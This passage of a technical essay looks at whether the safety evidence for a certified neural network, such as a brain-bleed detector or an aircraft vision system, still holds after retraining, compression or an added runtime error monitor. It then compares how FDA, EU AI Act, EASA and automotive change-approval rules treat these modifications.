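An earlier method by Ugare and two colleagues transfers parts of a proof between approximate versions of one network. It handles only certain kinds of input change and relies on verifiers that sometimes fail to prove a true requirement.

For very small changes, the old cases are certain to suffice. If the update changes only the last layer, Ugare and colleagues prove that the same tree of cases settles the requirement as long as the total change in the weights is at most

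$$\delta = \frac{m}{\lVert C\rVert\,\eta}$$

Here *m* is the margin by which the old proof succeeded, *C* holds the numbers that combine the outputs into the requirement, and η is the maximum length of the feature vector. If the requirement is that the cat logit exceeds the dog logit, *C* is (1, −1), which has a length of 1.41. If the margin is also 2 and the feature vector is never longer than 20, δ is 0.071. This limits the square root of the summed squared weight changes, so if the change is spread evenly over the 2 million weights in a ResNet-50's last layer, each weight can change by 0.00005.

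In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) compute a region around the trained weights before the network is updated. Every weight setting in the region meets a stated requirement, such as a minimum accuracy on the original task. If a later update lands outside the region, software moves the weights to the nearest setting inside it. The original weights alone form a valid region but permit no update, so the researchers look for the largest region they can certify.

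This is the clearest exception to the third step of the argument, because the evidence covers many functions from the start. But the experiments only constrain average accuracy, so an update that keeps accuracy above 95% can still introduce negative flips, which are inputs the old network classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. The guarantee also depends on a finite sample of the original task.

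Formal proofs exist mainly for small networks. The collision-avoidance networks have 300 ReLUs each, and the largest network that Ugare and colleagues verified has 9,508. For most medical devices, the evidence that a change could invalidate consists of tests and field records.

A manufacturer that keeps its network fixed can also build on earlier proofs more safely. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) presents a method for recording combinations of ReLU states that a verifier has already ruled out and reusing them to check related requirements on the same network. It gives conditions under which this reuse is sound. When results are reused across different networks, much of the reuse is a guess that the verifier has to check.

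### Hard cases of "unchanged"

A separate program that reads a copy of the network's outputs clearly leaves the function as it was. Other additions leave the trained weights alone and still change what the network does:

| Addition | Trained weights | Predicted class | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate score from a copy of the outputs | same | same | same |
| Temperature scaling of the output | same | same | change |
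| Average over altered copies as the output | same | can change | change |
| Dropout switched on in use | same | can change | change from run to run |
| Updated batch statistics | same | can change | change |
| Conversion to lower precision | rounded | can change | change |

Temperature scaling changes the network's output for any component that reads the probabilities, so Bergna and colleagues classify it as post-hoc but not as preserving the original predictions. Using the scaled or averaged probabilities only as a separate score leaves the original predictions unchanged.

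If dropout stays on in use, the network no longer computes a fixed function unless the software stores the random choices. Suppose the predicted probability of a bleed on one scan varies from run to run with an average of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The average of 50 runs then has a standard deviation of about 0.028, so it falls below 0.5 about 24% of the time. Two readings of the same scan would fall on opposite sides of 0.5 about 36% of the time. Storing one fixed list of which units to switch off makes the result repeatable, but the network still computes a different function from the one that was verified.

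Batch statistics are easy to overlook because many people don't count them as weights. A batch normalization layer subtracts a stored average from each value and divides by a stored spread, and engineers sometimes update both to suit a new scanner. If the stored average is 2 and the spread is 1, a value of 2.5 becomes 0.5. Updating the average to 3 turns the same value into −0.5, which the following ReLU sets to zero. Some software instead computes the statistics from whatever inputs it processes together, so one patient's result depends on which other scans are in the batch.

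Lowering a network's precision is the most tempting change, since it makes the network smaller and faster and usually reduces accuracy only slightly. Li and Li (2025), in *MUC-G4*, tested how much of a proof remains valid afterward. They broke each proof about a collision-avoidance network into minimal pieces, each a combination of ReLU states that rules out a violation, and checked the pieces again after rounding the weights. Only 17.4% of the proofs kept all their pieces. Another 76.8% kept at least 95%, and the rest kept at least 90%. More pieces failed when a fifth of the connections were removed from digit classifiers. Fewer than half of the proofs about these classifiers kept 80% or more of their pieces, and one in six kept less than a fifth.

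An engineer can instead try to show that the compressed network stays close to the original. If no logit moves by more than 0.3, the predicted class can't change on any input where the top two logits are more than 0.6 apart. In *SimCert*, Li, Song and Li (2026) certify this kind of closeness for a stated share of inputs. They argue that requiring it for every input rejects too many useful networks, and that a yes-or-no test can't distinguish a compressed network that moves too far from the original on 0.5% of inputs from one that does so on 10%.

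The certified share, however, is a share of the volume of an input region or of inputs drawn from an assumed distribution around a reference input. Real scans occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, so a certificate for 99% of that space could leave out many of the scans that a hospital sees.

Even a proper monitor may require a new build of the software, for example to expose the features, and the new build may compute slightly different numbers. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) notes that testing an implementation against a trusted reference gives empirical evidence rather than proof, and that equivalent implementations can still differ numerically. This evidence is easy to collect, though, because comparing outputs requires no labels. If the old and new builds give identical outputs on a million inputs sampled at random from the field, then with 95%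 confidence they differ on fewer than 3 in a million field inputs. The engineer should also compare response times, since a monitor that shares a processor with the network can delay it.

An outside auditor may not be allowed to see the weights. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a cryptographic proof that a deployed model differs from a trusted one only by permitted kinds of update, without revealing either set of weights. That would let an auditor catch an undeclared retraining. But limiting the form of an update, such as the number of weights it may change, doesn't by itself limit how many predictions differ.

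### From the network to the whole system

If the fourth step holds, the old tests still describe the network, but they may no longer describe how well it works where it is now used. The commercial bleed detector that Chavoshi and colleagues followed found a smaller share of bleeds in routine use than in its clearance figures. Freezing a network preserves evidence about the old conditions, and a monitor may help show that conditions have changed, but the old figures still don't measure performance under the new conditions.

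A stronger objection is that approval covers a whole product, and a monitor changes the product whenever an alarm has consequences. Suppose a detector finds 450 of the 500 bleeds in 10,000 scans. A new monitor then withholds 600 results, including those for 60 bleeds the detector found and 30 of the 50 it missed. The device now reports 390 bleeds on its own, or 78% instead of 90%.

If a radiologist reads the withheld scans and finds 95% of the remaining 90 bleeds, the hospital finds about 475 in total, which is an improvement. But if the detector is meant to move urgent scans to the front of the queue, 60 patients with bleeds lose their place there, and the original test did not measure how long they would wait.

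The manufacturer can reply that the evidence about the network remains one part of a larger argument. Rueß and Burton sketch a safety case for an autonomous spacecraft in which evidence from before deployment supports the planning and perception components, and monitoring during operation supports a separate claim that the system stays within its safety limits. In such a case, adding a monitor leaves the evidence about perception in place, but the manufacturer has to supply evidence about the monitor and redo the reasoning that connects the parts.

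Rueß and Burton also describe a design, sometimes called Simplex, in which a monitor built with traditional methods switches control from the AI to a conventional controller when the AI proposes something unsafe. This takes the AI off the safety-critical path, which makes old evidence about the network less important and weakens the case for freezing it. If the monitor and the conventional controller keep the system safe whatever the network does, the manufacturer could also retrain the network. Rueß and Burton consider such designs suitable only for a small class of systems.

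Where no adequate fallback exists, rejecting a network's output creates a new situation to analyze. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) built a network that locates known runway points, such as corners, in a camera image and estimates the uncertainty of each location (*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*). They warn that in unfamiliar conditions the network could be badly wrong and still confident. Their software therefore finds the aircraft position that best fits the points, calculates where the points should appear from that position, and rejects the result if the calculated and original locations differ too much given the estimated uncertainties.

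The four runway corners give eight image coordinates, and six are needed to determine the aircraft's position and orientation, so only two are left for checking. If all the corners are wrong in a way that fits a runway seen from somewhere else, the check passes. When the check rejects a result, the aircraft has no position from the camera, and the manufacturer has to show that the aircraft can continue or abandon the landing safely.

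People also change their behavior when a system starts to give warnings. Suppose radiologists read every scan and catch 90 of the 100 bleeds that a detector misses. A new monitor flags 50 of the 100, and the radiologists catch 49 of those. But they have come to trust unflagged results and now catch only 35 of the other 50. In total they catch 84, fewer than before, although the network is unchanged and every alarm works as designed. The monitor helps only if they still catch more than 41 of those 50 unflagged bleeds.

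A trial run that records the monitor's alarms without displaying them can measure its miss rate and number of false alarms, but measuring how radiologists react to the alarms requires a study in which they see them. Retraining creates a different problem for users. They learn where a system tends to fail, and an update makes part of that knowledge wrong. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* identifies unexpected behavior as a risk for users, and *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that changing predictions without improving accuracy can needlessly disrupt systems built around the earlier model.

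The most serious objection is that a network with a known fault should be fixed. Kalita and Singh's retinal classifier missed most scans showing drusen. Even a perfect monitor would only flag those scans for a doctor to diagnose, so the classifier would still be of little use for drusen.

When faults are less concentrated, the choice between monitoring and retraining depends on the time frame. Suppose a frozen network is wrong on 5% of inputs and its monitor catches half of the errors, leaving 2,500 silent failures per 100,000 inputs. A retrained network is wrong on 4% of inputs, including 2% that the old one got right. With a monitor that also catches half of its errors, it leaves 2,000. Retraining is better in the long run, but the manufacturer first has to test the new network, and users need protection from the old one's errors until then. The manufacturer can add a monitor now and still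 replace the network later.

### A retrained network as the monitor

The manufacturer can also use the retrained network before replacing the old one, by running the two side by side. The old network still supplies every official output, and a disagreement between the two raises an alarm. If the alarm only adds a flag, even a badly flawed new network can't change an official result.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues' churn figures show what such a monitor would catch if the second network came from the same recipe and data as the first:

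| Test images | Errors caught | False alarms among correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 54% | 2.6% |
| House numbers | 70% | 5.9% |
| ImageNet | 45% | 5.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 69% | 11.4% |
| iNaturalist | 54% | 9.5% |

On 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the monitor would catch about 325 of 603 errors and raise about 246 false alarms. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) does about as well and needs no extra computation. If its scores followed Gaussian distributions, then at a failure AUROC of 0.93, typical for MSP on CIFAR-10, it would catch 56% of the errors at the same false-alarm rate. Repeating the original training therefore adds little beyond the scores the network already provides, though the two signals may catch different errors. A retrained network is more useful when its training includes examples of the old network's known faults.

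Prastalo and Jablonka tested a single extra network in a similar role. They ranked the deployed model's predictions by how much the extra network disagreed with them. The top 30% included 58% to 100% of the predictions that changed class under retraining. On every dataset, this was more than ranking by entropy found. But they were looking for unstable predictions, and a stable prediction can still be wrong. Two networks can make the same error if neither was trained on enough examples of a condition.

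Training methods that reduce churn can make a network a worse monitor. Bhojanapalli and colleagues' best-known remedy, co-distillation, trains two networks together and penalizes differences between their probabilities. On CIFAR-10, networks from separate runs of this method disagreed on 37% of each other's errors, down from 54%, while false alarms barely fell. *Positive-Congruent Training* introduced a more selective technique, which teaches the new network to copy mainly the old one's correct predictions. In principle, this would suit a monitor better because it should reduce false alarms without teaching the new network the old one's mistakes, but the published tests cover replacing the old network rather than monitoring it.

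If a new network is much more accurate than the old one, people will be tempted to follow it whenever the two disagree. Suppose a two-class detector is 95% accurate and the new one is 97% accurate, with 1.5% negative flips and 3.5% positive flips. Using disagreement as an alarm catches 70% of the old detector's errors and flags under 2% of its correct predictions, but the new network is also right in 70% of the disagreements. If people follow it in those cases, the new network is making the decisions and needs evidence of its own.

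Expert labels for the disagreements can supply much of that evidence. There would be about 5,000 disagreements in 100,000 cases, and the labels would show how many errors a switch would remove, how many it would add, and which kinds of patients would be better or worse off.

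## What regulators require when a network is retrained or a monitor is added

A regulator or assessor may have to approve a change to a product before the manufacturer can sell the new version, even if evidence shows that the new network is better. The usual test is whether the change could affect the product's safety, performance or intended use. Retraining almost always meets this test. Adding a monitor can also meet it, because it changes the product, and none of the main safety regimes makes approval depend on whether the network's weights have changed.

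The rules are easiest to compare when applied to two changes a manufacturer could make to an approved detector. The first is to retrain the network as a Bayesian neural network that makes the same kind of prediction from the same inputs. The second is to add a monitor that uses a copy of the logits and leaves the network and its predictions unchanged.

### Medical devices in the United States

Most AI-enabled medical devices in the United States reach the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows the FDA that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The regulation 21 CFR 807.81 requires a new 510(k) for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or for a major change in its intended use.

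The FDA's guidance *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change to an Existing Device*, final since October 2017, breaks this test into questions. Changes made only to strengthen cybersecurity, or only to bring a device back to its cleared specification, generally need no new 510(k). For other changes, the manufacturer has to answer these questions:

1. Does the change create or alter a risk of significant harm that the cleared device does not effectively control?
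2. Does it add or alter a risk control for a hazard that could cause significant harm?
3. Could it significantly affect clinical functionality or performance specifications directly tied to the intended use?

If the answer to any of these questions is yes, the change likely needs a new 510(k). If every answer is no, the manufacturer records its reasoning, confirms it with routine testing and releases the change without asking the FDA.

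The third question applies to the Bayesian version of a bleed detector because its sensitivity, the share of bleeds it finds, is a performance specification tied to its intended use, and a retrained network will find a somewhat different set of bleeds. The manufacturer could argue that equal sensitivity on a large test shows no significant effect, but that result alone doesn't settle the question, because the guidance starts with an assessment of what the change could do and uses testing to confirm it.

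If a detector has fallen below its cleared performance, as the one Chavoshi and colleagues followed did, the manufacturer would have a hard time using the exception for restoring a specification. The exception applies only if the change does nothing else, and retraining a network also introduces negative flips, which are cases the old network got right and the new one gets wrong.

The requirements for adding a monitor depend on how its score is used. If the device only records the score for the manufacturer, and the new code doesn't slow or alter the detector, clinicians see the same product as before, and the manufacturer can normally document the change internally.

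The 2017 questions don't mention uncertainty scores, so they don't settle whether adding one needs review. But showing the score to clinicians bears on clinical functionality, because a radiologist who sees "low confidence" beside a result has new information to act on. It may also create a new risk, because radiologists may read unflagged scans less carefully. If the manufacturer presents the score as protection against missed bleeds, it has also described a new risk control. Claiming a larger safety benefit for a monitor makes it harder to argue that the monitor needs no review.

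The manufacturer of a triage product, which only moves urgent scans to the front of the queue, can counter that a miss only delays the diagnosis, because a radiologist still reads every scan. An FDA reviewer could reply that a delay in treating a brain bleed is itself significant harm. Under the 2017 questions, the manufacturer makes that judgment first, and the FDA may see the reasoning only at an inspection.

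A monitor that withholds results is the clearest case, because it lowers the share of bleeds the device reports on its own, which is a central performance figure.

US law treats software that analyzes medical images as a device, so a company would probably need clearance to sell an external monitor like the one Fang and colleagues built from five networks. The original detector would keep its clearance because its manufacturer changed nothing.

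### Retraining approved in advance

A manufacturer can also ask the FDA to approve retraining before it happens by submitting a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025), the manufacturer files the plan with its application for the device, so one decision can cover both the device and its planned changes. FDA (2024) traces the idea to a 2019 discussion paper, and Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022. The FDA issued guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and the current version on August 18, 2025.

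A plan describes the intended modifications, sets out a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The protocol covers the data, the retraining procedure, the acceptance criteria and the way updates reach users. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can release a change described in it if the change follows the protocol and meets the criteria.

Suppose a plan allows yearly retraining on new scans with the same network design, and requires each new version to show, with 95% confidence, that it finds at least 90% of bleeds when tested on 500 fresh scans that contain one. A network that finds 465 of them passes. One that finds 455, or 91%, fails, because its true rate could easily be below 90%. A new version could pass and still miss bleeds that the old one caught, so a careful manufacturer would also limit these negative flips.

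That plan wouldn't cover a switch to the Bayesian version, because it doesn't include the change in design or the many runs per scan that a Bayesian network may need. The manufacturer could have described the switch in the original plan, with tests for accuracy and running time, but the FDA would then have to judge whether the description was specific enough to review. Adding a plan to a device that has none requires a separate marketing submission.

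This mechanism suits monitors well. A plan can let a manufacturer reset a monitor's alarm threshold for each new scanner, using a fixed number of labeled scans and a maximum miss rate. Resetting the threshold is a narrower and more predictable change than retraining, and it addresses data shifts that make the old threshold unreliable.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

A bleed detector sold in the European Union will also fall under the AI Act, which classifies AI as high-risk if it is part of a medical device that must be assessed by an outside body. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after the product reaches the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's high-risk requirements or alters the intended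 purpose. The high-risk requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

"Affects" can be read narrowly, to cover only changes after which the system might no longer comply, or broadly, to cover any change that requires the provider to produce the evidence of compliance again. The broad reading fits better with Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which refers to changes that "may affect" compliance and gives a change of software architecture as an example. Retraining a network as a Bayesian model changes its architecture and probably its measured accuracy, so unplanned retraining of this kind is very likely a substantial modification.

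It is less clear whether adding the monitor meets the definition. If the score goes only to a log, the detector's accuracy, its purpose and the information users receive stay the same, so little in the definition applies. If clinicians see the score, it affects human oversight, which under Article 14 includes helping people understand the system's limits and avoid relying on it too much. The monitor would then affect compliance by improving it. The definition doesn't specify whether an improvement counts, so the provider and its assessor have to decide.

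Either change can fall outside the definition if it is planned in advance. Article 43(4) also explicitly exempts changes to systems that keep learning in use, if the provider determined the changes in advance and included them in the technical documentation. The exemption does not mention offline retraining by the manufacturer, but the words "not foreseen or planned" in the definition appear to treat it similarly. How detailed the plan must be remains a matter of judgment.

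The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 law that amended the Act, brought monitors closer to the Act's concept of a safety component. In the text published in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. A monitor meant to catch missed bleeds fits that description, so a trained error predictor sold separately as a safety component for a medical device could itself be a high-risk AI system. A simple threshold on the logit margin is less likely to qualify, because the Act does not cover software that only follows rules defined by people.

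Someone other than the manufacturer may also make the change. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European policy institute CERRE, notes that whoever makes such a modification may become the new provider and take on a provider's duties, and that the original provider may also have obligations. CERRE calls it essential to clarify how far these obligations extend. A hospital that displays a second opinion beside a sealed device's result can argue that it has added a separate system, but that argument is weaker if the hospital's software hides some of the device's results.

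None of these duties applies yet. The Omnibus, which entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already need approval under other EU laws, including medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Until then, the EU's Medical Device Regulation governs changes to the detector. Under its Annex IX, changes that could affect safety, performance or the prescribed conditions of use need approval from the outside body that assessed the device. This covers retraining, and probably also a displayed score if the instructions tell radiologists how to respond to it.

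The transition rules give manufacturers a legal reason to freeze a network. Under Article 111, most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, which recital 177 equates with a substantial modification. A detector on sale before August 2028 could therefore avoid the new duties for years if its maker does not change it, but retraining could trigger them. Adding a monitor might also trigger them, depending on the meaning of "affects", which is unresolved. Planned Commission guidelines on substantial modification, listed on IPEX, the exchange platform of the EU's parliaments, could settle the point.

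### Aviation

Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, which contains the duty to repeat a conformity assessment, doesn't apply to aircraft. For products under the EU's aviation law, the Act instead requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new aviation rules, and those requirements don't include that duty. An aircraft manufacturer therefore still uses the older division between major and minor changes.

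Point 21.A.91 of Part 21, the EU's rules on certifying aircraft, defines a minor change as one with "no appreciable effect" on characteristics such as reliability, operation or airworthiness. All other changes are major. A design organization with the right approval can classify changes and approve minor ones itself, while major ones normally need approval from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency.

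EASA's guidance bases its criteria for major software changes on the software's assurance level, which runs from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E. Where a failure would have serious effects, a change to the executable code of level A or B software is generally major unless it only varies a parameter within a range already verified. For level C, the change is major if the code is "deeply changed", for example when software is re-engineered and moved to a different processor.

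In its Concept Paper, Issue 2 (2024), EASA plans to accept machine learning only at level C or below at first. This would normally exclude traffic detection on an aircraft that flies itself, because Cima and colleagues rated failures of that function Hazardous or Catastrophic. How most changes to the first approved networks are classified will therefore depend on what "deeply changed" means for a neural network. If the manufacturer only loads new weights, the network's behavior changes, but the program that runs it can stay identical. A Bayesian version also needs code to draw random weights and average the runs, which makes "major" the safer classification.

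The guidance also makes a change major if EASA has not previously accepted the method of showing compliance for such a change. This criterion could apply to the monitor as well. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, found that commercial aircraft contained no AI components, so manufacturers had no approved example to copy. The Concept Paper lists the classification of changes among the points where new guidance might be necessary.

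The Concept Paper is not binding, but applicants can use it to prepare for approval. Under its objectives for "learning assurance", meaning evidence about how a network came to behave as it does, a manufacturer that retrains a network would again have to document the training settings, show that training is reproducible, test the new network, verify its stability and robustness, and check that the version on the aircraft's hardware still performs as intended. The objectives that apply depend on the assurance level. If the intended operating conditions and the data stay the same, most of the evidence about them can be kept.

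The paper gives a Bayesian neural network no credit for estimating its own epistemic uncertainty. EASA addresses that uncertainty through the learning assurance objectives, for example by requiring data that cover the intended conditions. The paper does allow uncertainty estimates from any method to feed monitoring functions that support the safety case.

The monitor would help meet several other objectives:

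- The system should indicate its confidence in an output (EXP-04).
- It should check that inputs stay within the intended conditions (EXP-05).
- It should check that confidence stays within a specified level (EXP-07).
- The people who use the system should have procedures for handling the alarms (EXP-18).

The last of these makes adding a displayed score an operational change, since pilots need instructions and training for it. The manufacturer also has to update the safety assessment. If the assessment relies on the monitor as independent protection, the manufacturer has to check that the monitor's errors are not correlated with the network's, which is hard for a score computed from the network's own logits.

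Aircraft designers can sometimes assign a lower assurance level to a component when an independent one backs it up. For now, EASA doesn't allow this for items within the machine-learning part of a system, so adding a monitor doesn't lower the requirements for the network.

Some post-hoc methods count as changes to the model. The Concept Paper includes an objective to identify conversions and optimizations made after training and validate their effect on the model's behavior. Computing a separate uncertainty score does not change that behavior, but Gaussian Process Activations replace functions inside the network and would probably fall under this objective.

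### New aviation rules since 2025

On November 10, 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a formal proposal that it describes as a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness responding to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency explains that it would not permit networks to keep learning during operation in certified environments. Manufacturers would have to retrain offline and introduce new versions through controlled, documented changes.

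The proposal's general requirements still have to be connected to the rules for each part of aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would do this in 2026. Under its terms of reference, EASA expects to amend the related certification specifications and guidance, where new criteria for major and minor changes could appear.

In June 2026 the agency also released a proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper, which extends it to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more autonomous systems. The agency accepted comments until August 12 (EASA, 2026). A September conference paper lists the November 2025 proposal and the proposed Issue 3 among the agency's recent work, but no second proposal (EASA, 2026). For an applicant, Part 21 is therefore binding, Issue 2 is usable guidance, and the rest is still in preparation.

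The industry standard, which SAE International and EUROCAE are writing jointly as ARP6983 and ED-324, is also unfinished. Their committee presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), reports about 1,800 comments in the first ballot and a target date of June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of December 31, 2026. The first issue will cover only supervised networks trained offline, up to level C.

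The draft's central concept is the machine-learning constituent, a bounded set of one or more models and the data processing they need, treated as a single entity for assurance. Where the manufacturer draws the boundary could determine how much existing evidence is affected by adding a monitor. If an error predictor belongs to the same constituent as the detector, adding it changes that constituent, even though the detector's weights stay the same. If the predictor is a separate constituent, or the monitor is ordinary software outside the detector's constituent, the detector's constituent can stay unchanged. The manufacturer would still have to reassess the system that contains the detector and the monitor.

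According to a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, a deployed model is software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. A retrained model would need to be qualified again. The same presentation says that qualified software can have open problem reports, which record known faults. A frozen network with a documented weakness could therefore stay in service, with or without a monitor for that weakness, if the weakness is acceptable under the safety assessment.

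### Road vehicles

For cars, the best-known rules on changes are voluntary standards. ISO 26262, which covers the safety of electrical and electronic systems, is in its second edition (2018), and a third is in preparation. Part 8 requires an impact analysis for every proposed change. The manufacturer identifies the affected documents and components, assesses the possible effect on safety, and has authorized people accept or reject the change. If they accept it, the manufacturer updates the affected evidence and any safety reviews the change undermines before release.

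ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for AI. It is a publicly available specification, a temporary ISO document that can later become a full standard. Under it, the manufacturer builds a safety argument from evidence about the data, the trained model and the model's behavior on the road, and keeps the argument valid after release. If field data reveal a problem, the manufacturer may retrain the model, which then needs new evidence before it goes into vehicles.

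Replacing a pedestrian detector that triggers automatic braking with a Bayesian version would require new tests of the network and the braking function. If the new network needs several runs per frame, the manufacturer also has to show that the car still brakes in time. The braking function's requirements and the description of its operating conditions can stay the same if the change doesn't affect them.

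The network's test results remain valid only if the monitor can't interfere with the network. The ISO 26262 term for this is freedom from interference. A monitor on the same processor could delay the network, overwrite its memory or corrupt the data it exchanges with other components, and the manufacturer has to rule out each possibility. If the safety case also relies on the monitor, the manufacturer has to analyze whether a single cause could make both the network and the monitor fail.

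The alarm also needs its own analysis. If a low score makes the car brake or hand control to the driver, a false alarm creates a new hazard, such as an unnecessary stop on a highway. If the car only stores the score for engineers, that hazard doesn't arise. Neither standard specifies how many predictions must change before an update counts as significant, so the manufacturer's engineers and any independent assessor have to decide.

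UN Regulation No. 156, which the EU applies to all new cars, requires manufacturers to determine whether a software update affects any system with type approval, the official approval of a vehicle design. In the EU, these systems include automatic emergency braking. Retraining its detector could change its performance, and so could adding a monitor that suppresses or triggers braking. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, so no federal agency approves either update in advance.

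### The answers compared

| Rule and status, December 2026 | Retrained as a Bayesian network | Monitor added | Left to judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA 510(k) rules; software guidance final since 2017 | New 510(k) very likely | Usually none if the score is only logged; likely if clinicians act on it; very likely if results are withheld | Whether the effect or the possible harm is "significant" |
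| FDA change control plans; current guidance from August 2025 | No new submission if the authorized plan describes it and it passes the tests | Same | Whether the plan is specific enough |
| EU AI Act; duties for medical devices start August 2, 2028 | New assessment very likely unless planned in advance | Unclear if clinicians see the score; unlikely if it is only logged | What "affects" compliance means, and how detailed a plan must be |
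| EU aviation, Part 21; binding, with AI-specific rules still proposed | Probably major | Possibly major, especially for a new compliance method | What "deeply changed" means for a network |
| ISO 26262 (2018) and ISO/PAS 8800 (2024); voluntary | Impact analysis, then new evidence for the network and the function | Impact analysis, then evidence of no interference and analysis of false alarms | Whether the effect on safety matters, and how much evidence is enough |

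Manufacturers can raise the open questions with a regulator before they build anything. The FDA gives written feedback on planned submissions through its Q-Submission program. In its September paper, EASA recommends early, non-binding technical exchanges to avoid late surprises in certification. It suggests that applicants describe the system's function, operating limits, human role, data, validation evidence and monitoring after deployment before discussing detailed approval routes.
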